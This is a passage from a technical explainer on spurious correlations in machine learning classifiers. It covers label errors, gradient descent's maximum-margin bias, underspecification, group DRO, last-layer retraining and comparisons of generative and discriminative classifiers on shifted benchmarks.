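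Arjovsky and colleagues raise the same objection in an imaginary conversation between two students at the end of their paper. One student observes that several people often label the same image to make the label nearly deterministic. If the labelling process is also the same everywhere, p(y|x) will be stable, and ordinary training has a good chance of succeeding. The other replies that some labels don't come from the input. For instance, the input might be an X-ray and the label the result of a biopsy on the same patient. The X-ray may not show everything that determines the biopsy result, so if some hospitals treat more serious cases, a spurious feature such as the hospital's equipment could add information in training.

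In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) measured how often the labels are wrong in ten standard benchmark test sets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, showed flagged examples to five people each, and counted a label as an error if fewer than three agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3% and varied widely between datasets.

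| Dataset | Label errors |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% |

These rates are lower bounds, because people checked only labels that the algorithm had flagged. The objection holds well for MNIST and CIFAR10, where the rates are comparable to the 99.9% and 99% rows of the earlier table. Even at these rates, likelihood would slightly favour a model that uses a spurious feature if that feature predicted the errors, but the boundary would hardly change. The objection is weaker for ImageNet, where only about half of the 2,916 errors in the test set had a single clear correction. In the others, people saw both the original class and the algorithm's suggestion, saw neither, or couldn't agree.

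Northcutt and colleagues found that label errors were mostly systematic rather than random. On the wrongly labelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. The images must therefore contain clues to the mistakes, and learning them raises a model's likelihood. These clues may not be spurious features such as backgrounds. If a labeller confuses two similar animals, the animal's own appearance predicts the mistake.

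The average reliability of the core feature can also be misleading, because its noise may be concentrated in a few difficult images. Suppose 10% of a set of animal photographs are so blurred that the animal's shape gives no information about the label, while in the rest shape determines it. The background matches the label 85% of the time in both groups. Shape alone gives an accuracy of 95%. The classifier with the highest likelihood uses shape in the clear photographs and background in the blurred ones, for a training accuracy of 98.5%. If the background later matches only 10% of the time, its accuracy drops to 91%. If shape's 5% of errors were instead spread evenly over all the photographs, shape would always outweigh background, and accuracy would stay at 95%.

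Ahuja and colleagues mention blurred objects as a rare exception to their claim about human labels, because people may use the background to label them. If everyone calls a blurred animal in a desert a camel, the label is noiseless given the whole photograph, but not given the animal alone. The objection therefore has a gap, because noiseless labels rule out a likelihood advantage for the background only if the core feature alone determines them.

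There is little direct evidence of how often spurious features add information in practice. Qiao and Low argue that information missing from the input acts like label noise, so noise is more common than the rate of outright labelling mistakes suggests. They also added label noise to real datasets and found no clear evidence that methods designed to resist spurious correlations did better than standard training. They conjectured that spurious correlations may harm standard training less in practice than in theory. But they reversed labels independently of the image's features, so their experiments don't test the case where a spurious feature predicts the noise, as colour does in Coloured MNIST.

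## Which boundary is chosen when many fit the training labels perfectly?

If the core feature alone determines every label, likelihood doesn't penalize a model for ignoring the spurious feature. A bird's appearance determines whether it is a waterbird, yet the neural network trained on Waterbirds reached only 60.0% accuracy on its worst group. The network had labelled all its training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Many other boundaries would also have fitted every training label, and likelihood does not rank them, so the choice between them depends on the training procedure.

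### Why likelihood stops ranking boundaries

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x, whose sign is the predicted label. If we code the labels as y = 1 and y = −1, the signed score s = y(w·x) is positive whenever the prediction is right. The log loss of logistic regression on that example is

log(1 + e^(−s)).

Training data are separable if some boundary gets every label right. Multiplying all of a model's weights by the same positive number changes its scores but doesn't move its boundary, which is where the score equals zero. Suppose one separating boundary gives every example a signed score of 1, with a log loss of 0.313 nats, and another gives every example 0.1, with a loss of 0.644. If we multiply the first model's weights by 10 and the second's by 100, every signed score becomes 10 and both losses fall to 0.00005. Larger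 weights can bring the loss of any separating boundary as close to zero as we like, but never to zero, so the likelihood has no maximum.

Large models can often fit the training labels perfectly with many different boundaries. When separable data have more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions separate them, and only some of these generalise well (*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, 2022).

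### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that in logistic regression the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough.

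We can also find this separator by minimizing the squared norm ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, while keeping every training example's signed score at least 1. The nearest example is then 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest margin.

This happens because, under the log loss, an example with a large signed score s pulls on the weights with a strength roughly proportional to e^(−s). An example with a score of 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, these ratios increase until only the examples nearest the boundary influence its direction.

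Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t steps, the training loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the distance from that direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the distance left after 1,000 steps therefore takes about a million steps, by which time the loss has fallen by a factor of 1,000. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks makes the distance fall as (log t)/√t instead.

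Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

On the validation images, the loss more than doubled while the error fell. The growing weights made the network more confident on all images, including those it still got wrong. Early stopping based on validation likelihood would have selected the network from epoch 50, which made the most mistakes of the three.

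The theorem covers linear classifiers but only a few special cases of deep networks. The result also depends on the algorithm and the loss. In one experiment, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, separated the data without approaching the maximum-margin boundary. Losses that decay much more slowly than an exponential don't lead to that boundary either.

### When the widest margin uses a shortcut

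Maximizing the margin can produce a robust boundary. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, considered data with a core feature equal to the label and a spurious feature equal to B or −B. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the signed score is w₁ + Bw₂ when the spurious feature matches the label and w₁ − Bw₂ when it contradicts it. Both scores must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The maximum-margin separator therefore ignores the spurious feature, however rarely that feature contradicts the label.

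Real photographs also contain details unique to each image, which a flexible model can use to memorise the image's label. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues represented these details by giving each example a random noise vector. With enough dimensions, these vectors are nearly orthogonal, so adding weight along one changes that example's score and hardly affects the others.

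Suppose there are 32 training examples. The core feature has size 1 and always matches the label. The spurious feature has size 2 and contradicts the label in three examples. The noise vectors are orthogonal, each with squared length r² = 369. Raising one example's score by an amount a through its noise vector adds a²/369 to the squared norm of the weight vector.

A separator that uses only the core feature has a squared norm of 1. One that uses only the spurious feature needs a weight of ½, which contributes ¼. This gives the three exceptions a signed score of −1, so the model has to memorise them by raising each score by 2, at a cost of 4/369 each. The total is

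1/2² + 4 × 3/369 = 0.28,

so the shortcut has a much smaller norm than the core feature. Memorising all 32 labels without either feature is cheaper still, at 32/369 = 0.087. The true minimum is 0.067, and combines all three methods. The core feature contributes 0.067 to each signed score, the spurious feature adds or subtracts 0.195, and memorisation supplies the rest.

Memorisation doesn't help with a new example, whose noise is orthogonal to the noise in the training set. The example's signed score is 0.067 + 0.195 = 0.262 if the spurious feature matches the label and 0.067 − 0.195 = −0.128 if the feature contradicts the label. The classifier labels all its training data correctly but misclassifies every new example on which the spurious feature contradicts the label.

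The core feature wins when it contributes more than the spurious one. Several changes to the example would achieve this.

| Change to the example | Core contribution | Spurious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 0.195 |
| Spurious feature of size 1 instead of 2 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| 11 exceptions instead of 3 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| r² = 10 instead of 369 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 640 examples with 60 exceptions | 0.42 | 0.41 |

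With the other values unchanged, the preference reverses when the spurious feature is smaller than about 1.13, when there are at least 11 exceptions, or when r² is below about 19. Shorter noise vectors mean that memorising each label takes larger weights. More exceptions add labels to memorise, while the weight needed on the core feature stays the same.

More data would help less if the core feature were noisy, as it was in Sagawa and colleagues' analysis. A model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, while one that relies on a reliable spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions. Both numbers grow with the size of the dataset. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error can be at least two thirds in a model with enough noise dimensions, but their proof applies only when at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. In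 simulations where 10% of the examples were exceptions, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model.

A noiseless core feature doesn't guarantee success on images either. In Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR10, the smallest norm that separated the classes kept growing as they added images, perhaps because larger samples contain more difficult cases. A model can avoid much of that growth by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core feature only for the few exceptions.

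They turned this into a bound. Let ρ be the norm needed to separate the exceptions with the core features, divided by the norm needed to separate all the data that way. If the spurious feature has size 1, the maximum-margin separator gives it a weight of at least 1 − 2√ρ. When ρ is below 1/16, the weight is above ½, so reversing the feature lowers the score by more than 1. That is enough to misclassify the majority examples nearest the boundary. In one of their tests on a deep network, a coloured line added to CIFAR10 images matched the class only during training, and accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points when that correlation changed.

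### What stopping early adds

Training always stops after a finite time, which can leave a spurious feature with some weight even if the widest margin ignores it. Take the data without noise vectors, with B = 1 and a spurious feature that matches the label in a share p of the examples. Nagarajan and colleagues simplified the loss to e^(−s), which is almost the same as the log loss at large scores. Gradient descent then pushes the spurious weight up in proportion to pe^(−w₂) and down in proportion to (1 − p)e^(w₂). The two balance when

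w₂ = ½ log[p/(1 − p)],

which is 1.10 if p = 0.9. The spurious weight stays there, and it becomes unimportant only because the core weight keeps growing. But the core weight grows with the logarithm of the training time, from about 6.4 after 1,000 units to 13.3 after a million. In the meantime the model classifies all four combinations correctly, but at 1,000 units a spurious feature six times as strong as in training could still override the core feature.

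To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that contradicted it. They duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates don't change where the examples lie, so the maximum-margin separator stays the same. Networks trained with the duplicates were still more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature at test time.

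### Equal scores and unequal failures

Models can also be equally accurate without fitting every training label. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the best predictor for the training distribution has to use a spurious feature. Their example of a conflict is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, in which case the ink would add information about the label, as colour does in Coloured MNIST.

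Underspecification makes a classifier's defects vary between training runs, whereas we would expect a structural conflict to produce the same defect in every run. To test for this variation, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the initial weights. They measured accuracy on ordinary test images, altered versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings.

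| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

On pixelated images, a network two standard deviations above the mean would score 24.5% and one two standard deviations below it would score 14.9%, although their scores on ordinary images would be almost identical. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which networks would do better on the altered ones. On average, a pair of networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. D'Amour and colleagues compared accuracies rather than likelihoods, so the networks' log losses may have been somewhat less similar than their accuracies.

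The differences between seeds are still small compared with the drop in accuracy that every seed suffers on pixelated images. Average accuracy falls from 75.9% on ordinary images to 19.7% on pixelated ones, and choosing the best of the 50 networks would recover only a few points of that drop. A larger network pretrained on 300 million images did much better on pixelated images, at 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But with altered contrast, its standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

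Even a simple model can be underspecified, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with an epidemic. In the standard model they used, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and only about 5% with the second. Even though the model is exactly right, the learner's forecast depends on where its search for the parameters starts.

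### Why weighting the exceptions may not work

Giving the exceptions larger importance weights, so that the rare groups count as much as the common ones, has only a temporary effect on a classifier that fits all its training labels. Multiplying an example's loss by 256 is the same as lowering its score by log 256 = 5.5, because 256e^(−s) = e^(−(s − 5.5)). As training continues and the scores grow, this fixed difference matters less. Weights can correct the imbalance that slows training on the data without noise, but they don't change the maximum-margin separator.

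Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR10, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs most of the weighted networks behaved like unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes over nine seeds. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that the effect faded during training.

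A penalty on large network weights restored some of the importance weights' effect, presumably because it keeps the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy about relying on the penalty, because the influence of the importance weights then depends on a setting unrelated to the shift. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the fading effect in terms of gradient descent and margins.

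Discarding data can work better than weighting it. In the example with 32 points, suppose we keep the three exceptions and only three of the other 29. The groups are then equal in size, and the maximum-margin separator gives the spurious feature a weight of zero. But the core feature contributes only 0.016 to each score, so accuracy on new examples relies on their noise being almost perfectly orthogonal to the training noise.

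Sagawa and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. When they weighted the groups to have equal importance, their smallest network reached 74.4% worst-group accuracy, but their largest networks fell below 40%. Training a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the data raised its worst-group accuracy to 84.9%. Its average accuracy was 88.9%, about the same as that of the small network trained on all the data.

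### Training for the worst group

A learner can also change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the highest average loss over the groups:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for test examples. It also helps little with a model that fits all the training data, because zero loss on every example means zero loss in every group. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) therefore combined group DRO with either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

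| Dataset and regularisation | Average loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Even with standard regularisation, group DRO considerably improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but it didn't on CelebA. Regularisation without group DRO greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A regularised model can't fit every example, and one that minimises the average loss, as maximum likelihood does, loses accuracy on the small groups first. Group DRO reduces average accuracy little, if at all. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, its average accuracy was 96.6%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary training. With early stopping, its average accuracy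 was between one and three percentage points lower than ordinary training's across the datasets.

On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, early stopping helped but a strong penalty did not. With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%. The right kind of regularisation therefore depends on the task.

### Retraining only the last layer

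A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer is a linear classifier that combines them. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that standard training often learns the core features well but weights them wrongly in the last layer. The paper's method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers fixed and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. It achieved the best results of its time on popular benchmarks. In large networks trained on ImageNet, retraining the last layer also reduced reliance on backgrounds and textures, and took only minutes on a single graphics processor.

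When 16 of the 32 points are exceptions, a separator trained on the noisy example gives the spurious feature no weight, which is why balanced data help. Retraining the last layer on balanced data depends on the core feature still being present in that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that important features are sometimes lost in earlier layers. Fitting the new classifier to selected features from every layer gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

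To build the balanced dataset, someone usually has to identify and label the spurious feature. In 2025, Li and colleagues tested training without those labels. They balanced only the classes, trained every network from scratch, and chose settings by accuracy on the original distribution. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 68.9%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. Most waterbirds still appear on water after the classes are balanced, so the background still helps predict the class.

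Li and colleagues also tried two methods that use one network's errors to decide which examples a second network should concentrate on. These scored 28.9% and 32.9% on the worst group in Waterbirds, and on CelebA both did worse than standard training.

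## Do generative classifiers hold up better in experiments?

Li and colleagues compared generative classifiers against baselines, including the class balancing and two-network methods that did little for Waterbirds. One generative classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4% on the same photographs without any information about the backgrounds. But *Generative vs Discriminative* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026) found that generative classifiers usually did worse on the worst group than discriminative ones in experiments on synthetic data and text, even when the two had almost the same number of parameters.

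### Five benchmarks

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify a photograph, they added random noise to it and used the network to predict that noise, conditioned on each class in turn. They chose the class with the smallest average error over 100 samples of noise, so choosing between two classes takes 200 passes through the network. The error approximates −log p(x|y), but it comes from a reweighted bound on the likelihood, so the training is only close to maximum likelihood.

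For text, they used an autoregressive model, which predicts each word from the words before it. They put a class marker in front of the text, so adding up the log-probabilities of the words gives log p(x|y) exactly.

Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, Li and colleagues used Camelyon17 (tissue slides, trained on three hospitals and tested on a fourth), FMoW (satellite images, tested on a different period and scored on the worst region) and CivilComments (online comments, classified as toxic or not and grouped by the demographic they mention). They chose settings and stopping points without knowledge of the shift, using class-balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on validation data from the original distribution. For the discriminative image classifiers, they tried three sizes of ResNet, a standard image network, with four learning rates and four penalties on large weights,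 but they used default settings for the diffusion models.

| Dataset | Standard, before shift | Generative, before shift | Standard, after shift | Generative, after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

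The figures after the shift are worst-group accuracies, except for Camelyon17, where they are accuracies on the fourth hospital. The standard network scored 32.2% on Waterbirds, far below the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported, but their network was pretrained on ImageNet.

The generative classifiers did best after the shift on all five datasets, but their lead over the best discriminative method ranged from 46.5 percentage points on Waterbirds to 0.5 on CelebA. The lead was 12.5 points on Camelyon17, 4.0 on FMoW and 3.3 on CivilComments. On CivilComments and CelebA, discriminative training with balanced classes was more accurate than the generative classifier before the shift. On CivilComments, this discriminative training scored 90.1% on average and 58.1% on the worst group, while the generative classifier scored 10.3 points lower on average and 3.3 points higher on the worst group.

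Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds of classifier followed the same trend, so the generative ones did about as well after the shift as their higher accuracy before it would predict. On CelebA, CivilComments and perhaps Camelyon17, generative classifiers did better after the shift than discriminative ones that were equally accurate before it. They also did so on two more image datasets, Living-17 and especially Entity-30. The diffusion results in the main plots all come from checkpoints of a single run per dataset, so they don't show how much accuracy varies with the random seed.

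### Testing other explanations

Differences in model size don't seem to fully explain the results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 helped. In the text comparison, the discriminative network was larger, with 67 million parameters against 42 million. Larger generative classifiers did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a smaller model did better after the shift than one 5.5 times as large.

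The generative classifier's lead may also have come from the encoder that compresses each image for the diffusion model, because other researchers had pretrained it on additional images. Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple linear compression computed from each training set. Accuracy on the fourth hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. The pretrained encoder therefore contributed a good part of the lead on Waterbirds, although 61.7% is still almost twice the standard network's score. For CelebA, Li and colleagues also gave the discriminative classifier extra data by pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled images. This improved its results but closed little of the gap to the generative classifier.

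Li and colleagues explain their results by the gradients during training. Once a discriminative classifier can confidently predict the labels of majority examples from a spurious feature, those examples have almost no loss left and stop changing the weights. A generative classifier still has to model the rest of the input, so they keep affecting its weights. Li and colleagues measured the gradient from each training example on CivilComments, with toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient soon vanished, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two groups had similar gradients throughout training, and both rose slightly.

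This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it. A generative model can always raise the likelihood of a single text slightly, so its gradient would persist even if the model learned nothing more about toxicity.

In the most informative test, Li and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only what it predicted. They moved the class marker from the front of the text to the end, so the network learned p(x) from predicting the words and p(y|x) from predicting the final marker. They compared this with training the network to predict only the final marker.

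| Order on CivilComments | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only the label, after the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text made no difference unless the label came first. Li and colleagues concluded that the advantage doesn't come from learning better features of text in general. The test also bears on the choice between joint and conditional likelihood, because

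log p(x) + log p(y|x) = log p(y) + log p(x|y).

Both sides are the joint log-likelihood. Since log p(y) is constant when the class frequencies are known, the networks in the last two rows maximize the same quantity on the same data. Their worst-group accuracies still differ by 26 points, so the joint likelihood alone can't explain the generative classifier's advantage.

Architecture also affects worst-group accuracy. The discriminative network in the main comparison scored 53.3%, 17.6 percentage points more than the one in this test, although both learned only to predict the label.

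Within a single training run, likelihood tracked accuracy fairly well. On CelebA, class-balanced accuracy rose as the diffusion model's validation loss fell, and on Waterbirds, accuracy dropped when the loss began to rise again. Among the older flow models, those with the highest likelihood classified worst, but the models compared had different training objectives.

A generative classifier can also be accurate without describing images well. Li and colleagues point out that we can mix the same unrelated distribution r(x) into every class, replacing p(x|y) with λp(x|y) + (1 − λ)r(x). The model may then give real images a much lower likelihood, but if the classes are equally common, its predictions stay the same because the same amount is added to each class.

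### Is the advantage due to removing noise?

All of Li and colleagues' image classifiers were diffusion models, so their robustness might come from training on noisy images rather than from modelling p(x|y). Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) had already found evidence for the noise explanation in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They built classifiers from three text-to-image models: two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and one autoregressive model, Parti. Each classifier worked by comparing how well the model fit an image given different prompts, such as "A bad photo of a dog".

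One test used pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either shape or texture. People's shape bias averaged 96%. Jaini and colleagues also measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
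|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| Parti | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B (discriminative, 4 billion training images) | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, diffusion noise in training | 57% | 57% |
| ResNet-50, diffusion noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% |

Adding diffusion noise to an ordinary discriminative network raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. Noise tends to hide fine texture and leave the overall shape visible. But the same change lowered accuracy from 56% to 43%, so a higher shape bias doesn't guarantee robustness. Parti reached a shape bias of 92% without diffusion training, so noise can't be the only source of shape bias. Its accuracy, though, was close to that of the plain ResNet-50. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that the text-to-image models differ in size, resolution, training data and language encoder, which makes it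 hard to attribute a difference between them to one cause.

In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) removed some of these differences by comparing only models trained on ImageNet. They tested each model on 100 classes of ordinary photographs and on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

| Classifier | Photographs | Sketches |
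|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.0% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/32 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 55.2% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% |
| Autoregressive classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% |
| Flow classifier | 51.1% | 14.6% |

The diffusion and autoregressive classifiers are both generative, and they differ by one point on photographs but by almost 20 on sketches. With ten sketches per class, the sampling error is about 1.5 points for each classifier, too small to explain the gap on sketches. Chen and colleagues concluded that the diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. The flow classifier is only weak evidence for this, because it also did poorly on photographs. A fourth generative classifier, trained on noisy images with a different method called rectified flow, scored 50.3% on photographs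 and only 3.9% on sketches, so training on noisy images isn't enough to make a classifier robust.

The generative classifiers scored higher than the ResNets on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The diffusion classifier scored 16.2% and the autoregressive one 10.0%, compared with 2.0% to 6.8% for the ResNets. But ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. Discriminative vision transformers, which have a different architecture, scored between 14.4% and 21.7%.

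Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, found that diffusion classifiers are much less accurate on images from low-density regions of the training distribution. Fine-tuning a model to generate more such images raised accuracy by up to 3.8% on standard and shifted datasets. Kim and colleagues call these images minorities, but they identify them by how poorly the model reconstructs them, not by a conflict between the label and a spurious feature. A waterbird on land may therefore not count as a minority, because both the bird and the background can be typical.

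Chen and colleagues didn't test Waterbirds or Camelyon17, where generative classifiers had their largest lead over discriminative ones. Training an autoregressive image classifier on those two datasets would show whether a generative classifier can achieve that lead without diffusion. Another experiment could add diffusion noise to the discriminative networks' training images to see whether that closes the gap.

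### Why LDA's advantage disappears

On Li and colleagues' synthetic data, LDA was more robust than logistic regression when the core feature's standard deviation was 0.15, but less robust when it was 0.6. We can derive most of this reversal from LDA's weights if we leave out the noise features and assume unlimited data.

When features are uncorrelated within each class, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance. The core feature has mean 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so its weight is 2/σ², where σ is its standard deviation.

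The spurious feature is B or −B and matches the class 90% of the time. Its mean in class 1 is 0.9B − 0.1B = 0.8B, and its variance is B² − (0.8B)² = 0.36B². The class means differ by 1.6B, so the weight is 1.6B/0.36B² = 4.44/B. With equally common classes,

log-odds = (2/σ²) x_core + (4.44/B) x_spurious.

In the minority group of class 1, the spurious feature is −B and contributes −4.44. LDA then predicts class 1 only if (2/σ²) x_core exceeds 4.44, or

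x_core > 2.22σ².

The threshold would be zero without the spurious feature. At σ = 0.15 it moves by only 0.05, but at σ = 0.6 it moves by 0.8, close to the class mean of 1. In the true posterior, the spurious feature contributes log 9 = 2.20 nats, so the threshold moves about half as far.

| σ | LDA's threshold | Minority accuracy, LDA | Minority accuracy, true posterior | Minority accuracy, core feature alone |
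|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 88.9% | 95.8% | 98.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 63.1% | 84.3% | 95.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 36.9% | 69.5% | 90.9% |

Li and colleagues say that LDA gives more weight to features that agree consistently with the label. The formula only partly supports this. The core feature's weight does fall from 89 to 5.6 as σ rises from 0.15 to 0.6, while the spurious feature's weight stays the same. But at σ = 0.67, LDA gets half the minority group wrong because of its Gaussian assumption, even though the core feature alone would be right 93% of the time and the spurious feature alone 90%.

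This calculation explains LDA's failure at 0.6 but not its success at 0.15, which depends on scarce data and many noise features. Li and colleagues used 1,024 noise features, and logistic regression kept a large weight on the spurious feature until it had thousands of examples. LDA put almost no weight on that feature with as few as 16 examples. When there are fewer examples than features, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin separator, which can rely on the spurious feature and memorise the examples that feature would misclassify. In the same setting, LDA's formula requires the inverse of a covariance matrix that can't be inverted, so LDA's result also depends on what the software substitutes for the inverse.

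They mapped the outcomes for 32 training examples in "generalisation phase diagrams", varying B, σ and the variance of the noise features. When the noise features were large, LDA was better on both ordinary data and the minority group, because logistic regression overfitted. When they were small, logistic regression was better on both. In a region in between, logistic regression was better on ordinary data and LDA was better on the minority group. The opposite combination was very rare.

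The size of the spurious feature, B, also affects the two methods differently. LDA's weight on the feature is inversely proportional to B, so the feature's contribution stays at 4.44 whatever its size. A maximum-margin separator relies more on the feature as B grows.

Li and colleagues assigned Waterbirds and FMoW to the first region, CelebA and CivilComments to the third, and Camelyon17 to the border between them. They based these assignments on which classifier had done better, since nobody knows how to measure B or the noise variance for photographs. So the diagrams can't yet predict which classifier will do better on a new dataset.

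### A matched comparison with the opposite result

Kasa and colleagues objected that comparing LDA with logistic regression mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the estimation method. LDA has an exact formula that works especially well when its Gaussian assumptions hold, while logistic regression fits its weights iteratively and can end with a poor boundary when data are scarce.

They instead compared two small neural networks of the same width and depth, both trained by gradient descent. The discriminative network was a multilayer perceptron with 17,410 parameters. The generative network, MADE, had 18,440 parameters and modeled each feature as Gaussian given the class and the preceding features. The spurious feature again matched the label 90% of the time. They varied the amount of data, the distance between the core feature's class means and the number of noise features,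 and used five random seeds.

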